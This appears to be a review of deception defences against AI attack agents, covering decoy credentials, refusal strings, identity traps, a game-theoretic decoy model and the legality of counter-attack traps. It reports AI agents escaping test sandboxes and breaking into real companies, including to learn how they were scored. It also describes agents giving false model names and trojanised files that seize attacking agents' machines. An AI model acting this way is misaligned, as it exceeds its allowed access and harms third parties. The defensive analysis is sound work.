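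Across eight attack agents, the number of runs that broke into the real target fell from 46 of 48 to 38 of 48. The trap captured a key in nine runs, all involving the same two agents. Three agents running on Claude models recognised the attempt to harvest credentials and refused. Another agent, Strix, runs its attack tools in a sealed-off area that has no access to the key, so it couldn't have sent the key even if the model had complied. Such isolation protects an attacker from many counter-attack traps even when the model fails to detect them, but it requires a more careful set-up.

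In both designs, the real target stays reachable, so the protection lasts only while the agent prefers the bait. The router that Roh and colleagues built doesn't depend on this preference, because it keeps a confirmed attacker on the isolated copy even if the agent has become suspicious. The defence still worked when the attackers had instructions to distrust conveniently placed shortcuts, as all of them did. With fake pages and credentials planned in advance, ARTEX compromised 20 of 40 real targets without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of the 40 defended runs were valid. On 20 new targets, it went from 15 compromises to none. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 26 of 40 to 5.

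The weakness is in how the router recognises a client. In the experiment, each attacker had its own connection to the application. In a real deployment, the router would have to identify clients by something like a session or network address, and an attacker who changed it would start again as a new client.

The fake services in *Say Shibboleth* don't need an injected instruction either. They require a model name and some writing before granting access. One offers the deployment keys for a set of electrical substations. Agents often first give a placeholder or the name of a retired model, which the service rejects before prompting them again. The required writing includes a log entry and a plan for undoing the change.

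Pasquini and colleagues call any point where a visitor has to supply input a gate. They measure how well a gate $g$ distinguishes between agents by

$$\delta(g) = \mathbb{E}_{c \neq c'}\left[\mathrm{TV}\left(g(A_c),\, g(A_{c'})\right)\right]$$

Here $A_c$ is an agent with configuration $c$, meaning its model and harness, and $g(A_c)$ is the distribution of what that agent enters at the gate. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The formula averages this distance over pairs of different configurations. If all agents enter the same thing, the gate scores 0. If no two agents' answers overlap, it scores 1, and a single answer can tell them apart. Opening a home page scores very low, and writing a paragraph scores much higher.

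Agents were far more willing to answer a gate than to follow an injected instruction. In a direct comparison, agents gave their model's true name in 14 of 15 runs with the gate and in none of 30 with the injection. No agent treated the gate's request as hostile during the attack. The researchers admit that the boundary between a gate and a prompt injection is hard to draw. But a gate's request comes from the service's own rules, and the agent has to answer it to reach its goal.

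In the main test, the system had to choose among 15 models. On the two services that collected both a name and some writing, it chose correctly in 91% and 92% of runs, mostly because agents gave their real names. The declared name alone identified the model in 88% and 90% of runs, and the writing alone in only 45% and 54%. Accuracy with both hardly changed when the attacker used a harness or pursued a goal that was absent from the system's training data.

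An operator who knows about the trap can tell the agent to give a false model name. In a test of six models, the agents did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of identifying models by their declared names fell from 95% to 8%. A classifier that used the agent's writing still identified the model in 77% of runs, but it had already seen these models do the same task, so a real defender might do worse.

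The researchers propose trusting a declared name only if the system has writing samples from that model, and otherwise relying on the writing. This raised the accuracy of the combined method from 8% to 79%. But all the false names in the test were of models not in the system's collection, which made them easy to reject. If an agent falsely claimed to be a model in the collection, a defender following this rule would accept the claim. The defender could ignore declared names, but they are more accurate than the writing when agents tell the truth.

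Pasquini and colleagues expect any trap to become less effective as knowledge of it spreads, so they built a system that generates new ones automatically. One agent designs a fake service, and others attack it. The system then asks each attacker whether it thought the service was a honeypot and why it behaved as it did. Another agent uses the answers to revise the trap. A defender can therefore check whether a trap arouses suspicion before real attackers see it, provided the test agents resemble those attackers.

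## What a decoy is worth once attackers can check it

Each check for traps takes an attacker time, adds model fees or risks exposure. Most attackers will act on whatever they find without checking if that burden is high, but if it is low, a defender can plant many decoys and catch nobody. In *Calibrated Bait*, Gans (2026) works out in theory how the burden of checking changes what a defender should do.

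### Gans's model

In the model, a defender has genuine access keys and decoys called honeytokens, which raise an alert when someone uses them. An intruder finds a key and believes it is a decoy with probability *q*. The intruder can use the key, leave it alone, or first pay for a private test. Using a genuine key gives the intruder access and harms the defender, while using a decoy lets the defender detect the intrusion and learn how it happened. The defender therefore wants the intruder to use the key only if it is a decoy, which is when the intruder would rather leave it alone.

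Economists call this kind of problem Bayesian persuasion. One side decides in advance what the other can observe, and the other knows the rule and draws sensible conclusions from it. Here the defender chooses which decoys to mix with genuine keys and which to keep apart.

Game theorists had already studied decoys. *Deception by Design* found in 2015 that a defender's payoff jumped when honeypots rose from 40% to 41% of systems, because the extra decoys changed the attacker's decision. *Bayesian Persuasion and Costly State Verification* (Pramanik, Roy and Venkatesh, 2026) lets the person being persuaded pay to learn the truth. Gans combines costly checking with a defender who gains only from the intruder's mistakes.

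If catching an intruder is valuable enough, the defender wants the intruder to be only just willing to use a key. But an intruder who is close to indifferent also gains the most from checking whether a key is genuine, because a check helps less when there are few decoys to avoid or few genuine keys to find. Gans shows that this holds for every informative private test, including imperfect ones.

### A worked example

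The following numbers are invented, and the set-up is simpler than Gans's. Suppose the intruder gains $g = 10$ from a genuine key and loses $l = 30$ by using a decoy. Using a key without checking is worthwhile as long as

$$(1-q)\,g \ge q\,l, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q \le \frac{g}{g+l} = 25\%$$

If a test is always right and raises no alert, its value depends on what the intruder would have done without it. An intruder who would have used the key avoids the loss on decoys, so the test is worth $q\,l$. An intruder who would have left the key alone can now use it when it is genuine, so the test is worth $(1-q)\,g$. The two values are equal at a decoy share of 25%, where the test reaches its maximum value of 7.5.

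Suppose a defender has 90 genuine keys and 60 decoys, and a different intruder finds each one. The defender gains 100 for each intruder caught and loses 10 for each genuine key an intruder uses. If intruders can't check the keys and the defender mixes them all together, 40% are decoys and the intruders use none of them. The defender does better by mixing only 30 decoys with the genuine keys and putting the other 30 where they are obviously fake. Intruders then use all 120 keys in the mixed group, so the defender loses 90 genuine keys but catches 30 intruders, for a net gain of 2,100. This is worthwhile only because catching one intruder is worth more than three genuine keys.

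The table shows what happens when checks get cheaper.

| Cost of a check | Defender's arrangement | Genuine keys used | Decoys triggered | Intruders' total | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 or more | 30 decoys among the 90 keys | 90 | 30 | 0 | 2,100 |
| 3 | The same, so intruders check | 90 | 0 | 540 | −900 |
| 3 | 10 decoys among the 90 keys | 90 | 10 | 600 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 decoys among 77 keys, 55 among the other 13 | 77 | 5 | 620 | −270 |

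If a check costs 7.5 or more, the option to check changes nothing. If it costs 3, intruders will check unless the decoy share is at most $c/l = 10\%$, where $c$ is the cost of the check. The defender therefore has to move 20 of the 30 decoys out of the mixed group. Intruders then don't check, but the possibility of checking still raises their total from 0 to 600 and cuts the defender's from 2,100 to 100.

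At a checking cost of 2, the defender can hide at most six decoys among the 90 keys, and six catches no longer make up for 90 losses. The defender does slightly better by grouping 13 of the genuine keys with 55 decoys. About 81% of that group is then fake, so the chance of finding a genuine key is too low to justify the cost of a check, and intruders stay away. Gans likewise finds that when checking costs are low, the defender may do best to concentrate decoys where they discourage attacks, depending on how many decoys already exist and how much it costs to rearrange them.

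A defender with few decoys may not need to change anything. The invented freight company has one decoy among eleven entries, or 9.1%. If that decoy were a honeytoken, checking an entry would save the intruder about 2.7 on average, less than the check's price of 3.

### Why fewer alerts can mean the same number of thefts

When the cost of a check falls from 7.5 to 3 and the defender adjusts, the number of triggered decoys falls from 30 to 10, but intruders still use all 90 genuine keys. Gans concludes that alerts are an unreliable measure of how exposed the real resources are. This result holds only in the middle range of costs, and only when the defender has enough decoys to need separate groups. At a cost of 2, intruders also use fewer genuine keys.

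A defender who doesn't notice that checks have become easier is worse off. In the second row of the table, alerts stop while the thefts continue. A security manager who saw 30 alerts last year and none this year might conclude that the attackers had given up.

A company needs evidence besides alerts to know whether its decoys are working. It can look for genuine keys used from unfamiliar places, although a careful thief may hide their location. It can also hire testers who make a known number of attempts and report which keys they found and which they avoided. If the number of alerts falls, the company can plant decoys of a new design next to the old ones. Intruders who trigger the new decoys but not the old ones have probably learned to recognise the old design.

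Laboratory studies largely avoid this problem because the researchers know about every attack. When Tracebit reports the share of its runs in which canaries gave a warning, the total includes attacks that set off no alert. A company knows only about the attacks it has detected, so it can't calculate the same percentage for its own network.

### What a check costs an AI attacker

AI agents probably make decoys easier to check. Gans notes that after the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigators reconstructed roughly 17,600 automated actions spanning four and a half days. An agent working at that pace can add a few checks with little extra effort. Tracebit's *deception vs autonomous ai attackers* raises a similar concern that AI can process far more data than a person when deciding whether something is a canary.

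Better decoys make each check less useful. *PHANTOM* (2026) describes honeytokens tailored to the organisation that plants them. Automated scanners would flag 13% of these, compared with 39.1% of decoys made from templates. If a scanner never flags a genuine key, a scan that catches a share *a* of the decoys is worth $a\,q\,l$ to an intruder who would otherwise use every key. In the worked example, where a quarter of the keys are fake, the scan is worth about 2.9 against template decoys and 1.0 against tailored ones, so an intruder would pay 2 for it only against template decoys.

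Some decoys take a lot of work to check even when the attacker knows they may be there. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) tested RedHerring, which plants decoys in source code to distract AI agents that search it for security flaws. The researchers told an agent running on Qwen3.8-Flash that the code might contain decoys. After the warning, the agent spent less effort on decoys, but they still took up about 30% of the text it generated. It confirmed 37.2% fewer real flaws than an agent given the same warning but code without decoys.

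This result is compatible with the tests of Rouxii, in which Cordeiro and colleagues found that agents recognised far more honeypots once they knew the telltale signs. The agents received different kinds of help in the two cases. A general warning raises the attacker's estimate of *q* but doesn't help it check, whereas a list of telltale signs makes each check easier and more accurate. Defenders should therefore worry more about attackers learning what a particular decoy looks like than about them learning that decoys exist.

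### Checking a refusal string

A refusal string takes effect when the attacking model reads it, so the model can't safely check it the way it can check a honeytoken, which takes effect only when used. A filter or a second model has to read the string first. If the second model refuses to continue, the harness can treat the refusal as the test result, discard the entry and carry on.

Even then, a canary that fires when read raises its alert. Suppose that 20 of the intruder's loss of 30 comes from the alert and 10 from the halted run. A second reader can prevent only the halted run, which saves 10. At a decoy share of 25%, the check saves 2.5 on average, so an intruder wouldn't spend 3 on it. A filter for a known string takes almost no effort and would still be worth using.

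No reader can check Mantis's injected text in advance, since Pasquini and colleagues made it appear only after the visitor has exploited the decoy.

The size of the loss also matters. An operator who can start a new run may lose very little when an agent is halted. With a loss of 2 instead of 30, using a key is worthwhile until 83% of the keys are decoys. Even a perfect check is then never worth more than about 1.7, so the intruder would not spend 3 on one, and would also be hard to scare away. Thinkst, which makes canaries, argues in *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) that an attacker who wants access to a company's cloud "can't resist" a cloud key. In Gans's model, whether the attacker can resist depends on what it stands to lose and how much it must spend on a check.

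*Hacking the Hackers* suggests that an AI agent may not weigh these losses at all, since some models knowingly chose bait. An agent whose instructions never mention alerts may act as if getting caught doesn't matter, even though its operator would care a great deal. Gans's results therefore apply better to attackers whose operators have thought about decoys than to agents with simple instructions.

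### When suspicion alone deters an attacker

Tracebit's June 2026 canary study provides some evidence that suspicion can hold agents back. Tracebit ran ten leading models a total of 951 times against a simulated company account on Amazon's cloud, and compared attacks on the account with and without canaries. In 95.9% of runs, canaries warned the defender before the attack succeeded.

Agents reached the worst outcomes less often when Tracebit warned them of possible deception. Tracebit's July summary gives no figure for the reduction, so a defender can't use it to estimate how many attacks a warning would prevent.

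The warning may have made the agents think that more of what they found was fake, or they may have taken it to mean that their operator wanted to avoid traps. In the RedHerring experiment, the same notice about decoys reduced the number of real flaws the agent found even in code that contained no decoys, presumably because the agent dismissed some real flaws as fakes.

Tracebit points out that defenders can't use this method directly, because they don't write the attacking agent's prompt. They can plant a claim where the agent will read it, as Tracebit did with its fake penetration-test report. But an agent can also learn which resources exist from a list of supposed canaries, and if it doubts the labels, it can use the list as a guide. This may be why the report sped Astra up.

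A false warning about decoys also works only if enough other defenders have real ones. If every company claimed to have decoys and few had them, a well-informed attacker would learn to ignore the claim. Companies that plant real decoys make the warning more believable for everyone, including companies that have none.

Deterrence also gives up some detection. In the worked example without checks, mixing all 60 decoys with the 90 genuine keys stops every theft but produces no alerts, and the intruders remain inside the network, where they can look for another way to do damage. The arrangement fails once intruders can check a key at a cost of 3. Each check is worth 6 to them, so they test every key, take all 90 genuine ones and trigger no alerts. To deter them from the whole group, the defender would have to raise the decoy share from 40% to 70%, which takes 210 decoys for 90 keys.

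## Whether a trap string counts as hacking back

Decoys and refusal strings work inside the defender's own network, where an owner is largely free to store false or useless text. The law may apply differently when a trap affects someone else's computer. A victim hacks back when it responds to an attack by accessing or damaging a computer it doesn't own, without the consent of whoever controls it. Blocking an intruder's connection isn't hacking back, because the defender only refuses to serve the intruder. Ordinary deception, such as planting a fake password, isn't either, because it leaves the intruder's computer working as before.

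American, British and EU law have no offence of hacking back, so a prosecutor would have to prove an ordinary computer crime. Writers also use the term loosely. *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution* (2025), for example, extends it to files that affect an attacker who steals and opens them. Whether such a file is legal depends on what it does on the attacker's computer.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

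The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Two of its offences matter most for traps:

- Subsection (a)(2)(C) applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, and so obtains information from a "protected computer".
- Subsection (a)(5)(A) applies to someone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation.

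A protected computer is, among other things, one used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, even if it is abroad. In practice this covers almost any computer on the internet, including a criminal's. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Congress did not define "access". A first offence under (a)(5)(A) carries up to ten years in prison if it causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year or damage to ten or more computers. Otherwise the maximum is usually one year. The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies but has no exemption for victims.

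Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 applies to someone who knowingly does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer and either intends to impair the operation of a computer or program, or is reckless about doing so. Temporary impairment is enough, and causing an act counts as doing it. The offender doesn't need to have a particular computer in mind, so a defender can't rely on not knowing who would trigger the trap.

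The EU's Directive 2013/40 requires member states to criminalise intentional access to a system "without right" when the offender gets past a security measure. They must also criminalise seriously hindering a system by sending or altering data, and damaging or deleting data. They may exempt minor cases. The Budapest Convention of 2001, a cybercrime treaty that the United States and the UK have also joined, contains similar offences. Its explanatory report states that consent, self-defence or necessity can make otherwise criminal conduct lawful. A national court could therefore excuse a counter-attack, but the treaty doesn't require it to.

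### The American permission for defensive measures

One federal statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, could permit American companies to use some traps. The Act, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, allows a private entity to operate a "defensive measure" on its own systems for cybersecurity purposes, "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

Section 650 of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2024) defines a defensive measure as something applied to an information system, or to the information on it, that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. Congress excluded measures that destroy, make unusable, substantially harm or give unauthorised access to a system or information belonging to someone else who hasn't consented.

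A honeytoken easily fits this definition. A refusal string also fits, unless interrupting an agent's session counts as making a system or information unusable. It probably doesn't count, since the operator can restart the same agent on the same computer. Mantis's active mode doesn't fit, because it gives the defender access to another person's computer. A trap outside the definition isn't automatically illegal, but the defender loses this permission and has to rely on the ordinary law.

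The permission is also unreliable, because Congress keeps letting it expire. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) describes a lapse from 30 September to 12 November 2025 and another of several days after 30 January 2026. The next renewal left the substance of the Act unchanged, according to the law firm Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reported that a further stopgap moved the expiry date to 11 December, while banks and utilities asked for an extension to 2035.

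On 8 December 2026 the Act was due to lapse that Friday. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) describes a House spending bill, introduced on 8 December, that would extend the Act again. The permission would end if the Act lapsed, but the definition would survive because it is part of a different statute, the Homeland Security Act. Actions that companies took while the Act was in force keep their protection. It is less clear whether a trap is protected if a company plants it before a lapse and an agent reads it during one.

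### The argument that a trap is only text

A company that had planted a trap could defend itself as follows:

1. The company only stored text on its own computer.
2. The intruder broke in, fetched the text and chose to act on it.
3. Whatever then happened on the intruder's computer was the intruder's own doing.
4. The company therefore neither accessed nor damaged that computer, and committed no offence.

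This defence works well for a refusal string but poorly for a counter-attack trap. Describing the trap as text isn't enough, because (a)(5)(A) covers information as well as programs. A server also transmits a file when it answers a request, and the company set the server up to send it.

A defender who hides what a trap does has a weak claim that the intruder caused the harm. The Melissa virus of 1999 spread when people opened an infected Word document, but its author, David Smith, still pleaded guilty to a federal computer crime. Under a general rule of federal criminal law, a person who wilfully causes an act is as guilty as if they had done it directly.

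English law offers a defender some support. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin did not cause the death of the adult who chose to inject it. But that ruling depended on the adult's choice being free and informed. A disguised script hides what it does from the agent that runs it, and the agent's operator may not know that it has run anything.

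Good motives don't remove intent either. A company that sets a counter-attack trap intends to open a connection to the attacker's machine. In their paper on Mantis, Pasquini and colleagues suggest that the defender could then gather intelligence, seize the machine, or use it to get into the attacker's network. With a refusal string, the company intends only to stop the agent, so a court would have to decide whether that counts as damage.

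In a 2012 debate about authorisation, Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency, argued that victims may have authority to follow their own stolen data onto the thief's computer. Orin Kerr, a law professor, replied that only the computer's owner can authorise access to it, whoever owns the data. Kerr's reading fits the statute better, because the offence is accessing a *computer* without authorisation. Eugene Volokh, another law professor, suggested that the traditional right to defend one's property might still provide a defence.

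An agent's compliance with a trap string isn't a good substitute for consent from the owner of the computer it runs on. An operator who lets an agent run any command hasn't agreed to let strangers access the computer. A company could post a notice on its server saying that visitors consent to countermeasures, but an agent on a hijacked computer can't consent for the computer's owner.

Someone who asks for a reply may not be consenting to every kind of reply. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a former employee, Lennon, sent a company about five million emails. The High Court in England held that the company implicitly consented to receive email, but not email sent to disrupt its system. A prosecutor could similarly argue that an agent's request for a password isn't consent to receive text designed to disable the agent. The comparison isn't close, because Lennon's emails were unsolicited, whereas the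 trap answers each request once, and the intruder had no right to make the request.

The hardest question for refusal strings is how much impairment counts as damage. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a federal appeals court let a company sue over a flood of calls and emails because they had reduced its ability to use its systems. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) is more helpful to a defender. The Supreme Court described the Act's definition of damage as focused on technological harms, such as corrupted files, whereas a refusal corrupts nothing and the operator can start again.

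### Five traps

No published judgment or prosecution appears to deal with any of these five traps, so the assessments below rest on the wording of the statutes and on decisions about other technology.

| Trap | What the intruder's side receives | Likely position | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal string in the defender's own secret store | Text that the agent asked for | Lawful | Whether stopping an agent impairs a program, especially under UK law |
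| Endless false file system | Folder listings that the agent asked for | Lawful if it only delays | Whether heavy use of the attacker's resources is damage |
| Text that gets the agent to disclose its operator | A question or a form | Lawful if the agent answers from what it already knows | Whether a search of the operator's files counts as the defender's access |
| Mantis's active mode | A script that opens a remote connection | Unlawful | Whether self-defence or a similar defence applies |
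| BlackSea's trojanised file | A program with a hidden function | Unlawful | The same |

A defender who uses a refusal string is in the strongest position when the attacker uses a commercial model, because the refusal then happens on the provider's servers, through a guardrail the provider built for this purpose. It would be hard to call this unauthorised damage to the provider's computer. Text that makes a model produce garbage carries slightly more risk, because the program malfunctions instead of working as its developer intended.

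Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act is the most worrying for defenders, because it can cover even temporary impairment of a program. A prosecutor would still have to show that storing text in one's own secret store is an unauthorised act in relation to another person's computer. Such a case seems unlikely to succeed against a company that put one string in one decoy.

A tarpit, such as an endless file system, runs on the defender's computer and only answers requests. *Into the Gray Zone*, a 2016 report on active defence from George Washington University, put tarpits and honeypots at the low-risk end of the range of active-defence measures. Delaying an intruder this way is close to ordinary deception.

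Mantis's tarpit is also meant to waste the attacker's computing time and run up its model fees. Higher fees are a loss, but the offence requires damage, which means impairment. The extra fees are also small. In Tracebit's October tests, nine traps together added about $16 to the cost of each Astra run, so it would take about 300 runs to add $5,000.

A trap would be much closer to *Pulte* if it flooded an attacker's own server until the server stopped responding, or if it kept an agent cracking encryption for hours on its operator's machine. The defender can reduce this risk by limiting how much data the trap sends and how much work it gives the agent.

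**A request for the operator's identity.** When an agent names its model to one of the fake services in *Say Shibboleth*, the defender only reads its own records. A small public deployment of these traps has recorded real attack attempts. Pasquini and colleagues report that in one attempt, the trap identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness.

An agent may also know its operator's name from its instructions, and could give that too without looking anything up. The legal risk rises sharply if the trap tells the agent to search the operator's files for a name, an address or an API key, because the defender is then using the agent to collect information from a computer the defender has no right to enter. AgentTrap, which tries to get the agent to find and send its operator's API key, does this or comes very close to doing so. Using the key afterwards would be a much clearer offence.

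American courts have ruled on a related police technique. In 2015 the FBI took over a website that distributed child abuse material and had it send code that made visitors' computers report their real internet addresses. In *United States v. Horton* (2017), a federal appeals court held that this was a search of the visitor's computer, even though the visitor had come to the site. The case concerned constitutional limits on the police, so it doesn't settle what "access" means in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but it suggests that judges will care where the information came from. The FBI had also applied for a warrant, which a private company can't do.

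Mantis's active mode runs commands on the attacker's machine, which is access without authorisation. Even the test command that confirms the connection probably obtains information, so (a)(2)(C) could apply before the defender damages anything. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues accept that Mantis's active mode and BlackSea can count as hacking back, and consider them "not generally applicable" for that reason.

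BlackSea, an open-source tool released with *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026), leaves trojanised files where an intruder will find them. These files look useful but contain a hidden program. When an attacking AI agent downloads and runs one, the defender can run code on the agent's machine. The trap contains no instruction addressed to the model. In the researchers' tests, this kind of manipulation worked almost every time, even on leading models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

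An intruder that steals BlackSea's file and chooses to run it hasn't consented to what the file does, just as Melissa's victims didn't consent by opening a document. The file is a program built to give the defender access, and it works only because the intruder doesn't know this. BlackSea therefore doesn't support the argument that the intruder harmed itself, though it might look like the best case for it.

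The researchers examined twelve open-source attack tools. Most ran the agent's commands in a container, a partly sealed-off area of the operator's machine, but in ten of the twelve, someone attacking the tool could reach the machine itself. A defender who did this would be committing further intrusions and could no longer claim that the agent had done everything. A thief may also sell a stolen file, or an investigator may open it while examining the thief's server, and the hidden program would then run on the buyer's or investigator's computer too.

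### Who owns the computer at the other end

A trap may reach a computer that does not belong to the attacker. The US Department of Justice warns victims of cyber incidents against hacking back, partly because many attacks come from computers that the attacker has taken over.

In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a counter-attack trap could have harmed a third party. According to HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, an OpenAI agent under test escaped to the internet through an unknown flaw in a software proxy. It then found an unsecured public service for running code, took full control of it, and used it as a base for the attack. Had Hugging Face planted a counter-attack trap, the script could well have run on that service and broken into the system of an owner who was already a victim.

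*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how their evaluation was scored. If a script had instead run on OpenAI's own research computers, Hugging Face would have gained access to a laboratory that hadn't meant to attack it. Those computers might hold unreleased models or other people's data.

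Other laboratories besides OpenAI had such incidents in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta confirmed a similar intrusion, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed intrusions too, and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026) put the number of companies at three.

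The companies whose systems the models entered were victims, and the activity would have looked hostile from inside their networks. A refusal string would have been a good response, because it could have stopped the agent without harming the laboratory. A counter-attack trap would have damaged or exposed computers whose owners had made a mistake, and it couldn't have deterred those owners because they hadn't decided to attack anyone.

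Tracebit reported that at the Black Hat security conference, after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI advised defenders to use honeytokens because attackers slow down when they can't tell whether a credential is real. These decoys sit in the defender's own systems, and using them does not require the defender to enter anyone else's.

A third possibility is that the attacker rents the machine from a cloud company, which owns the hardware and may have other customers using it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also expect attacks to spread their steps across several models, vendors and platforms, so a successful trap might disable one rented server while the rest of the attack continues elsewhere. Reporting the server to the cloud company is slower, but the company can lawfully shut it down and may be able to see what else the same customer is running.

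Who owns the computer running the agent matters less for a refusal string. If the computer has been hijacked, the string doesn't access or change the owner's files or programs, and the owner may even benefit when the agent stops.

Whether a trap is legal can depend on where the affected computer is, as well as who owns it. British and EU law can apply when the computer is on their territory, even if the defender is elsewhere. So a company in Texas usually can't know which country's law its counter-attack trap will break until someone runs the script.

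### Whether to legalise private counter-attack

The main American proposal was the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act. Tom Graves, a Republican congressman, introduced it with Kyrsten Sinema, a Democrat, in 2017 and reintroduced it with other co-sponsors in 2019. It never got out of committee.

The bill would have exempted files that report their location after an intruder copies them, as long as they did not destroy data, impair the essential functions of the attacker's computer or open a backdoor. It would also have given victims a defence to prosecution if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack or monitor the attacker's behaviour. Victims would have had to notify the FBI before doing so. They would have lost the defence if they destroyed other people's data or broke into a computer that the attacker was using but did not own.

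Under those rules, a stolen file that only reported its location would probably have been legal. Mantis's active mode and BlackSea would have fallen outside the exemption for such files, because both create a way into the attacker's computer. They would have had trouble qualifying for the separate defence too, because the notice to the FBI had to name the intended target, and a company that plants a trap doesn't know who will trigger it. A trap that ran on the hijacked service in the Hugging Face attack would also have broken into the kind of computer that the bill protected.

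Supporters of legalisation argue that the police can't protect companies from attackers in countries that won't extradite them. AI agents strengthen this argument because their attacks can finish before a company reaches an investigator. With a counter-attack trap, unlike older forms of hacking back, the defender doesn't have to guess where the attack came from, because the trap runs on a machine that the attacking agent is using.

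But using a machine isn't the same as owning it, and the 2026 incidents show that the difference matters in practice. Legalising hacking back would also give attackers a reason to work from computers whose owners would suffer most, such as hospitals. A victim that struck back would then harm those owners for the attacker. In 2017 Michael Rogers, then head of the National Security Agency, warned Congress against hacking back, which he compared to adding more gunfighters to the Wild West. His warning applies more strongly to automated traps, because they act without anyone checking the target first.

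An American exemption also wouldn't bind other countries. A company with immunity at home could still face charges in Britain or Germany if its trap ran there, and a foreign government might treat damage to its own operators as an American attack. The September 2025 campaign, for example, was apparently the work of a state-sponsored group.

Governments and companies already have slower but safer ways to act against attackers' computers. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had used court warrants to delete malware from more than 4,000 American computers, most of them belonging to victims. Microsoft has repeatedly asked judges for orders to seize internet domains that criminals use. In both cases, someone has to identify the targets and a judge has to review the plan first. These methods can't stop an agent that finishes its work in 15 minutes, but victims can cut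 the agent off from their own networks in that time without entering anyone else's.

Recent American proposals would give the government a larger role in choosing targets. In August 2025 David Schweikert, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill that would let the president issue letters of marque, the old commissions for privateers, against foreign cybercriminals. Such a commission would make the government responsible for the choice of target, but it wouldn't cover a company that set an automatic trap on its own initiative. The White House's cyber strategy of March 2026 promised incentives for companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. But a strategy can't create an exemption from a criminal statute, so a company that relied on it to use Mantis's active mode would still bear the legal risk.

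A narrow exemption for files that only report their location would be easier to defend than a general right to strike back. If such a file ran on an innocent person's computer, the owner would lose some privacy but the computer would still work, and the information could help the police find the attacker. The exemption would still need to limit what the file may collect, since the same program could return a bystander's documents as easily as an internet address.

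## Liability, privacy, contracts and entrapment

A company whose traps act only on its own systems will probably not commit a computer crime. It may still have to compensate someone if a trap stops their agent, and it may break privacy law or its contract with an AI provider. *What's in your honeypot* (Brown and Andel, 2019) examines the privacy and liability claims that American operators of ordinary honeypots might face. No court appears to have decided such a claim about a trap string, so lawyers have to reason from older disputes.

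### Who pays when a trap stops the wrong agent

Suppose the freight company hires a contractor to move its database. The contractor's agent opens the decoy secret and stops, the move finishes a day late, and the contractor loses $20,000. To win a negligence claim, the contractor would have to prove that the freight company owed it a duty of care and broke that duty. It would also have to prove that the loss was foreseeable and of a kind that courts compensate.

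It would be easy to prove that a company planting Tracebit's refusal strings could have foreseen harm to benign agents, because Tracebit discussed that risk in the same publication that introduced the strings.

The kind of loss is a bigger obstacle, because American and English courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen cut the power cable to an English factory. The factory recovered damages for the metal that spoiled in its furnace, including the lost profit on it, but not for the profit on the batches it couldn't melt while the power was off. A contractor whose agent sits idle is in much the same position as the factory was with those later batches. The claim would be stronger if the agent stopped halfway through the move and left the database corrupted, although courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

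This limit doesn't apply if someone gets hurt. An agent that stops while adjusting the pumps at a water plant could injure people, and the plant's owner would then face an ordinary negligence claim. Refusal strings don't belong anywhere such an agent might read them.

A contract may give the contractor a better claim than negligence does. If the freight company promised working access to its systems, it could be in breach when a trap cuts off that access, even if nobody was careless. But many commercial contracts cap damages or exclude lost profits, and courts usually enforce these terms between businesses. In English law, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and it can exclude liability for other losses from negligence only if the exclusion is reasonable.

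False documents carry a separate risk because the company knows they are false. Under American fraud law, someone who knowingly makes a false statement can be liable to people they had reason to expect would rely on it, as well as to those they meant to deceive. The freight company wants only intruders to believe its fake penetration-test report, but if it leaves the report in a folder it opens to an auditor or insurer, it has reason to expect them to believe it too.

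The company's duty to the reader therefore matters more than whether the text is deceptive. Jetstream Security's *A Court Just Fined Lawyers for Prompt Injection* (2026) describes two Brazilian lawyers who hid white-on-white text in a court filing, telling the court's AI to treat their case leniently. The court fined them about $16,000. A company does not owe an intruder the honesty that lawyers owe a court, so it has no duty to list its passwords truthfully.

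Giving notice helps when the company already deals with the people affected. The freight company can tell the contractor in writing that the account contains decoys, list the entries the job requires, and give a number to call if an agent stops. The company doesn't have to say which entries are fake. If the contractor then lets its agent open everything, the contractor would bear part of the blame, and many courts would reduce its damages.

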